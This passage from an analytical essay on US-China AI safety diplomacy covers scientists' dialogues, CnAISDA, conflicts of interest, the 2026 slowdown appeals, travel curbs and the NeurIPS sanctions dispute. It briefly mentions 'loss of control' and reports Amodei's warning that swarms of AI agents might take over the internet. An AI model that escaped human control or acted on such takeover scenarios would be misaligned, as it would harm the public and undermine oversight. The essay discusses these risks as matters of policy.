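- Researchers should explore joint work on AI models for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology.

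The delegates also noted that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either safety or security. Americans tend to use "AI security" to mean dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but a Chinese official who proposes talks on *anquan* may mean a different set of dangers. The delegates asked both sides to look for common ground on the two concepts.

The two governments have since started official AI talks, but neither has shown any sign of taking up the proposed ban on attacking data centres.

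### Papers with authors in both countries

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more with each other than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. It kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data.

Americans wrote a large majority of their AI safety papers without a foreign co-author, and China is the most common partner country in the fairly small share that remains. Authors are counted by where they work, so a Chinese scientist at an American university counts as an American researcher. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts once for China and once for Britain.

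The series ends before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues cannot have produced this collaboration. More likely, collaboration helped produce the dialogues, because organisers could draw on scientists who already knew each other's work. The figures also don't show whether Xiao was right to say in 2026 that researchers from the two countries had fewer chances to engage directly. Checking that would require a count of papers written since 2023.

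### Research that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which research two rivals could do together without helping each other too much. They judged four areas of research against four risks: that the work would advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or let a partner use the project to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main reason for their judgement |
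|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | The check concerns a claim that the developer has already made |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | The partners write down what both already know |
| Infrastructure | A shared computer cluster for safety research | Either partner could misuse the cluster or tamper with it |
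| Evaluation methods | Testing how well a model can hack | Ways of bringing out a model's full ability can also improve it |

They consider verification and protocols the less challenging areas for cooperation, though they do not advise rivals to avoid the other two.

The case for verification depends on the fact that confirming a claim can reveal less than investigating from scratch. An inspector who set out to discover what data a company used to train a model could learn a great deal else along the way. If the company has already named a dataset, the inspector only has to confirm or refute that the model was trained on it. The Open Skies Treaty limited disclosure in a similar way, by letting countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft only with certified sensors whose resolution everyone had agreed on beforehand.

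Verification still carries risks. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may learn how its security works. A partner who helps design a checking system could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make flaws harder to hide but would not rule them out.

Protocols carry less risk because they turn existing knowledge into agreed procedures. A protocol for reporting AI incidents could answer some of the open questions about the US-China incident channel. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use standards negotiations to favour their own products.

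One precedent for rivals sharing safety technology dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and the Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could set off a bomb alone.

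Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation but did not study its benefits. Research that is safe to share may still not matter much. Scientists' work on verification would probably matter if the two governments wanted to limit AI development, but the governments have not agreed to any limit that needs checking. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

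### Where official documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, the Oxford researcher Lujain Ibrahim and their colleagues compared 44 documents from the two countries' governments and companies. They read each document line by line in its original language, marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

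They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The topics they consider promising for dialogue include:

- how much users can find out about an AI system and its outputs
- whether AI systems work reliably
- how to involve companies, researchers and the public in AI governance
- how AI itself can improve safety.

Both countries' documents describe transparency in similar terms. An American standards agency treats it as the basis for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models.

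The study leaves out international declarations, which is one of its strengths, because a government may sign a friendly declaration without intending to act on it. It has more reason to mean what it tells its own companies.

The American evidence is now dated, though. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages come from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that much of American policy has continued, including export controls and an interest in global standards, but they acknowledge that the new administration avoids the word "safety".

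Agreement between documents also does not show that the two governments need to talk. If both already require transparency at home, each can continue to do so without the other. Dialogue is more useful where one country's safety depends on what the other does, as with an AI agent that crosses borders. Unlike the strongest overlap in the documents, the scientists' red lines mostly concern dangers of this kind.

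### What a joint text does

Joint statements record real agreement, but most of the signatories already agreed before they met. Yao, Bengio, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds of the Shanghai signatories had already signed at least one earlier statement. They may have changed their minds about particular remedies during the meetings, but few can have needed persuading that AI was dangerous.

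The new signatories in Shanghai included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. In 2024 the academy had persuaded 17 Chinese companies to sign voluntary safety commitments. Its staff had experience in winning such agreements from companies, which the scientists lacked. But they had done that work before they signed the statement, so it cannot be credited to IDAIS.

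Agreement among experts is also weak evidence of what governments want most. Before a United Nations meeting on AI governance in 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

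The texts have done more to spread a vocabulary. "Loss of control" was a specialist term a few years ago. The National Committee's delegates used it in 2025, and it is a heading in both editions of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in 2025 and updated by the Singapore AI Safety Institute in 2026. Xi Jinping spoke about losing control of AI at a conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time.

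The words have spread more reliably than their meaning. Experts commenting on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that China's leaders shared the worries of AI safety researchers. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. A researcher who hears Xi repeat the phrase could easily think that he has accepted the whole argument.

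The International AI Safety Report avoids some of these problems because it surveys evidence instead of recommending a policy. Governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but independent experts controlled the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But even a survey needs political support. The United States and China both took part in the 2024 interim edition. By 2026, China still backed the report but the United States had declined to, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (Equitable Futures, 2026), a newsletter critical of the American decision.

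### How pre-release testing reached the official agenda

In Venice, scientists asked for developers to prove to the authorities that their systems were safe. Ten months later, in Shanghai, they asked governments to require safety evaluations before release. In October 2025 the National Committee's delegates recommended official talks on testing methods. A year later Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for pre-release testing. The governments may have taken the proposal from the scientists, but this sequence alone does not establish that.

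But American officials did not need Chinese scientists or Bengio to tell them about testing AI systems before deployment. Biden's executive order had called for it in October 2023, nearly a year before the Venice meeting. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an OpenAI model.

The proposal also changed along the way. The scientists wanted compulsory testing in both the Venice and Shanghai statements, and in Venice they put the burden of proof on the developer. Bessent offered an exchange of best practices, which requires nothing of any company. His offer was closest to the recommendation of the National Committee, which he was addressing at the time. His staff may have read the committee's agreement, or may have picked a line that the audience would like.

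Officials could have had other reasons to want the exchange. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have argued safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government could propose an exchange solely to learn how its rival tests models.

Bessent's phrase "best practices" could cover test procedures, which are fairly safe to share, or techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, which are not. Which of these the two governments exchange will show how far they are willing to cooperate.

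Scientists and officials can arrive at the same fairly obvious idea independently, so a similarity between their proposals is not enough to show influence. Better evidence would be an unusual detail, such as the Venice proposal to tie market access to safety compliance, appearing in an official proposal soon afterwards. A change of position would also count, especially if officials had rejected a measure before the scientists briefed them and later accepted it for the reasons the scientists gave.

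Dated briefing notes, or testimony from an official who can say where a proposal came from, would be better still. Sarah Beran gave such an account for the military talks, but nobody has published either kind of evidence about pre-release testing.

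## How governments and employers limit what participants can say and do

Scientists usually sign joint statements on AI as individuals, but they also have employers, and many need a grant, a visa or an official's permission to attend the next meeting. Kraft (2000), in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, described the dilemma this creates. Closeness to government gives unofficial participants inside information and a chance to influence policy directly, but it also makes them less independent and weakens their capacity for critical thinking.

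Kraft's main example was ASEAN-ISIS, a network of research institutes that had met the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations every year since 1993. Its advice helped bring about a regional security forum. But some of its newer members were government agencies and tended to act as such. After Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia in 1997, several members drafted a critical statement. Others objected that the statement violated the principle of non-interference. The network never issued it, although some foreign ministers saw a copy.

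China used its leverage to limit discussion in a related network, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific. Taiwan was one of the main subjects the founders had wanted a safe place to discuss with China. China agreed to join only if nobody ever discussed Taiwan there and Taiwan had no member committee of its own. The other members accepted both conditions.

Kraft also expected that if unofficial talks follow governments' agendas too closely, they will eventually stop producing ideas that governments lack, and participants will only supply information. Too little independence could therefore reduce participants' influence as well.

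Distance from government does not always protect an organization from politics, though. In *Track 2 Diplomacy*, Job (2003) describes the Institute of Pacific Relations (IPR), founded in 1925 to improve relations across the Pacific. It had private funding, serving officials took little part, and it was supposed to avoid current political problems. It still fell victim to McCarthy-era politics in the United States and closed in 1960. Job concludes that access to senior decision makers can become a liability when the political climate changes, and that elite bodies are vulnerable if they have not kept broad public support.

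### Chinese scientists at Pugwash

The historian Gordon Barrett's article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* uses newly available Chinese archives to study China's part in the conferences from 1957 to 1964. It describes how high-ranking Communist Party officials helped choose the Chinese scientists, shape their message and set their objectives. Those objectives included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and displaying unity with the Soviet Union. In 1960, they may also have included opening a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

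The theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan represented China at the conferences from 1957 to 1959. He talked freely to other guests, including Leo Szilard, without minders or translators. But he had met Premier Zhou Enlai before leaving for the first conference, and the Foreign Ministry later received confidential reports on his conversations and the people he had talked to, according to Wu's (2023) review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*.

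In 1955 Bertrand Russell wrote to the geologist Li Siguang about the manifesto on nuclear war that he and Albert Einstein had prepared. Foreign Ministry officials held many meetings about the letter and drafted replies in Li's name, and the discussion reached the premier's office. Li, who was ill for much of that time, took no part, and Russell never received a reply.

His letter went higher in the Chinese government than he could have expected, but he learned nothing from it. Szilard could at least talk to Zhou, though he may not have known that his remarks would end up in a ministry file.

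The scientific exchange was genuine even though the state directed it. Another review of *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* notes that Barrett mostly portrays these men as "emissaries of the PRC state", but also that the conferences gave them real opportunities to discuss their research. The scientists' motives remain largely unknown because the archives contain so little about them.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

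In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes in the British and American governments. Those institutes test AI models, but CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions.

Singer and colleagues, who studied CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found no sign that it has its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's AI safety institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its website seems to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the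 reverse of the order in Chinese.

The people behind it have strong ties to the state:

- **Andrew Yao** has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping for his scientific work.
- **Xue Lan** advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 a committee that he chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to remain always under human control.
- **Fu Ying** does not appear on CnAISDA's website, but she announced it in Paris and wrote a newspaper article saying that it had been "established with government support".

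She did not say which part of the government, and Singer and colleagues could not establish it either.

They see these experts as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea for years and use any opening to get it adopted. Leading Chinese academics had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British and American AI safety institutes, announced that November, gave them a model. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and the next month the Communist Party's leadership made a system for supervising AI safety one of its goals. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become that institute.

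That competition is good evidence for the Carnegie view. If officials had designed the association and told the scientists to join, rival groups would have had little to compete over. But officials had their own reason to back the association, which gives the government a voice in foreign discussions of AI safety without requiring costly rules for Chinese companies.

The two explanations would lead to different results if safety conflicted with economic growth. By mid-2025, CnAISDA had not led to rigorous testing of frontier models inside China. Its members could still speak bluntly about the technology. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about the dangers of AI. Public criticism of a specific government decision by one of the members would be more revealing, but none of the statements that Singer and colleagues quote includes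 any.

In her article, Fu disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open models, which anyone can download. She acknowledged that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her argument is reasonable, and she may well believe it. But Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, and Xi has been promoting China as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A foreign reader cannot know whether Fu would have published the opposite view if she held it.

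### Whether closeness makes a better messenger

Supporters of contact reasonably reply that a scholar without ties to the government would have little to tell foreigners about it. Singer and colleagues say that academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and that university presidents are generally party officials. An American who wants a warning to reach the leadership is therefore better off talking to Xue than to a more independent scientist whom no official listens to.

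Some evidence suggests that such warnings reach China's leaders. Two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Much weaker evidence is that Xi's insistence in 2026 that AI stay under human control resembles the wording of the norms that Xue's committee published in 2021. The phrase is an obvious one, and the committee may have taken it from officials.

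The value of a participant's closeness to their government depends on what one wants to learn from them. Fu's connections are a reason to believe her if she says that Beijing would refuse a particular clause. But when a scholar with similar connections says that Chinese models are safe, those connections are a reason to ask for test results, because the government cares what foreigners think about the models' safety. Wolfgang Panofsky noticed in 1959 that even technical experts on nuclear testing tended to reach the conclusions their governments preferred.

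Listeners need to know what ties a participant has to the state to interpret what that person says. Russell thought he was writing to a fellow intellectual and misjudged who would read his letter. Someone who knew that Zhou Peiyuan reported to the Foreign Ministry could have deliberately used him to reach it. CnAISDA's unclear status makes this harder because foreigners can't tell when its experts speak for the state. That ambiguity may suit both the experts and the state.

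### Company scientists, funders and former officials

American participants rarely need government approval for what they say, but many must consider a current or future employer. Anthropic is the most awkward case because it is unusually outspoken about the dangers of both AI and China. The Next Web calls it the most "China-hawkish" of the American AI companies.

Tarun Chhabra helped lead the American delegation at the Geneva talks in May 2024 as a White House official, and by December 2025 he was working for Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. He said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies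 anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China.

On 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic published the paper "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". According to a centre at Fudan University, it warned that Chinese laboratories could exploit loopholes in the export controls and narrow the gap with American ones to a few months. Chinese readers objected, and so did ChinAI, an American newsletter about Chinese AI. Its issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

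An Anthropic scientist may disagree with the company's support for chip controls but would find it hard to say so to Chinese colleagues, who would have trouble judging whether the scientist's answer was sincere. Anthropic believes the controls protect the United States, but they also protect the company from competitors. Scientists at Chinese companies have the opposite interest, because their employers would gain if Washington lifted the controls.

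Such interests do not make a warning worthless. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much they matter. Suppose a listener thinks that a reported danger is as likely to be real as not:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's new estimate that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent scientist | 80% | 20% | 80% |
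| An employee whose company gains from the alarm | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| An employee whose company loses from the alarm | 40% | 2% | About 95% |

The new estimate is the chance of a warning if the danger is real, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of a warning if it is not. An employee who speaks against the company's interest is therefore more convincing than the independent scientist, because hardly anyone would do so over a false alarm. Listeners who disagree about what the company stands to gain will draw different conclusions from the same warning.

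Companies also depend on governments. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, several Chinese commentators thought that firms like Anthropic had themselves strengthened the state's claim to control their technology by stressing how much it mattered to national security, and that these firms now faced demands for full military access.

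Much less is known about the influence of funders. The foundations that paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue are publicly known, but the funding terms for US-China AI talks are mostly undisclosed. Kraft found that Southeast Asian governments gave money and political support to unofficial work as long as it reinforced their policies. In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the Indonesian scholar Jusuf Wanandi threatened to close his institute because he felt political support for it was fading. A funder could have a good deal of influence on the AI talks just by choosing which topics to pay for.

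Former officials who hope to return to government also have a reason to be cautious, because a remark made in Beijing could come up years later when a president considers them for a post or the Senate has to confirm them. Collin Burns lost his post at CAISI over an old association, his earlier work for Anthropic, but his case did not involve contact with China. There is no documented case of a participant in the AI talks staying quiet in order to get back into office, though such silence would be hard to document.

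### The slowdown appeals of 2026

Appeals in September 2026 to slow AI development, including an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", tested whether people with such ties could carry a message to the other side. Before that month's official talks, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that nobody knew how either government would respond to the call to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

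The appeal that drew the sharpest Chinese response was an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on 12 September. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and against remote use of data centres outside China.

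The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded the next day with an editorial calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

Amodei's two requests can be consistent. A country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead, so someone who fears a Chinese victory could want the chip controls so that the United States can slow down safely. But Beijing's objection is also reasonable, because if both countries slow down and the controls stay in place, China remains behind. Mutual restraint would then be worth much less to China than to the United States, and China would have less reason to choose it.

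The numbers above help explain why the essay persuaded only some people. An American reader may find the warning unusually credible because the head of an AI company is asking for limits on his own business, while a Chinese reader may see a company that is ahead asking everyone to stay where they are.

Academics at the Fudan University centre had already examined an earlier version of the idea. They explained accurately enough that Anthropic had suggested a conditional pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together under effective verification. They also discussed the company's "long-term positioning" and "AI safety narrative", so they seem to have treated the proposal partly as corporate strategy.

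Amodei's position does not explain the whole reception, however. In late August, two weeks before his essay, an account linked to Chinese state television rebuked Anthropic and demanded proof that American AI companies were under the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The chip controls are also American government policy, and Chinese officials would have raised them in reply to almost any American.

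The US government did not want a slowdown either. Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" on the same day that Guo criticised Amodei. Amodei's position probably made the message easier to dismiss, but there is little reason to think that scientists with no company ties would have succeeded with either government.

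The dispute did not stop the official talks. The opening round took place within days, and by 25 September the two governments had agreed on a channel for discussing incidents, which did not require either to give up its position on chips.

### Travel permits, visas and prosecutions

A government can also keep people from meeting at all. In May 2026 Chinese agencies began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. China had long restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but applying this to private companies was new. In 2025 the authorities had reportedly only told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United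 States.

By September the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover possible breaches of industrial and technological security. Both reports of the travel curbs rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment, so it is unclear how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

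These curbs seem intended to prevent technology leaks, but they also affect safety talks. The engineers who know the newest Chinese models are the most likely to need permission. A scientist who gets permission and wants it again has good reason to avoid saying anything at the meeting that might annoy the people who grant it.

The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to counter economic espionage but ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Scientists say visa restrictions for Chinese researchers are also a barrier. Many academics still act as if someone might investigate them. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". A professor at an American public university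 said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", and that his department now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-China partnership in AI research peaked in 2019, and the share of joint papers has since declined. The decline supports Xiao Qian's complaint that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to work together, even though the number of organised dialogues has grown. The timing is consistent with the China Initiative having reduced collaboration, but the pandemic began soon after the peak and visa rules tightened in the same years, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

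Other American restrictions apply to institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it. The listing does not prohibit talking to the academy, but a lawyer at an American university might well advise against it.

### The NeurIPS dispute

A dispute in March 2026 over the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) involved both countries' restrictions. NeurIPS, run by a foundation in San Diego, is one of the most important annual meetings in AI research, and tens of thousands of people normally attend. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

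On 23 March the organisers published a 2026 conference handbook that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions. As The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explained, the handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered far more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude. The policy would have shut out companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

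Chinese organisations and researchers reacted immediately. The China Computer Federation called on researchers to disengage unless the rule changed, and some senior researchers resigned, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, said the organisers had introduced "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Chinese bodies withdrew travel funding and called for a boycott.

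The organisers reversed the policy on 27 March. On the conference website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (NeurIPS, 2026), they blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and said they had never meant to exclude more people than the law required. The handbook still includes a note that the foundation must obey American sanctions law.

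Weeks later, the association still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists. One Chinese scientist, who had helped to run the review process in earlier years, told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared that officials would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers. So an American organiser's mistake set off the dispute, but after four days pressure within China was the main thing keeping Chinese scientists away.

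Still, they had reason to be angry, because a Chinese scientist cannot know whether next year's restriction will be another mistake or an actual change in American law. In 2004 the US Treasury had to reverse a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. Some researchers outside both countries also objected to one government being able to decide who publishes. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review any papers for NeurIPS that year. She welcomed the organisers' clarification the next day but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

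### Which side has less freedom

Chinese participants are less free than Americans to travel and speak publicly. The United States has no general requirement that AI engineers at private companies get permission before they go abroad. During the September appeals, American companies pushed for a slowdown in the same week that Trump denounced the idea. A Chinese scientist who publicly agreed with Amodei would have had to contradict a state newspaper and the foreign ministry, and would probably still have needed official approval for the next trip.

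Chinese scholars still express views of their own. Xiao publicly doubted the prospects for a sweeping framework with the United States, and Yao's warnings about extinction go further than anything Xi has said. Chinese scholars seem to have considerable freedom to discuss risks and methods, but much less to oppose a position once the government has announced it.

American participants are constrained more by commercial interests and the possibility of punishment afterwards. In China, officials mostly exercise control before a meeting, by choosing who goes or approving the trip. In the United States, trouble tends to come later, as it did for the nuclear laboratories when the Cox committee made its accusations. Scholars who do not know in advance what might get them into trouble avoid things that are legal.

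The two sets of restrictions also make it hard to find a place to meet. Xiao suggested meeting online or in third countries. Meeting in a third country removes the need for an American or Chinese visa, but Chinese engineers may still need permission to leave China. American organisers also remain subject to American sanctions law, as the NeurIPS organisers were even though they had planned the main conference for Sydney. Chinese engineers do not need permission to leave if the meeting is in China, which may be why company executives have been easier to find at dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai. But the Americans then have to travel to China, and some of them are afraid even to give a lecture.
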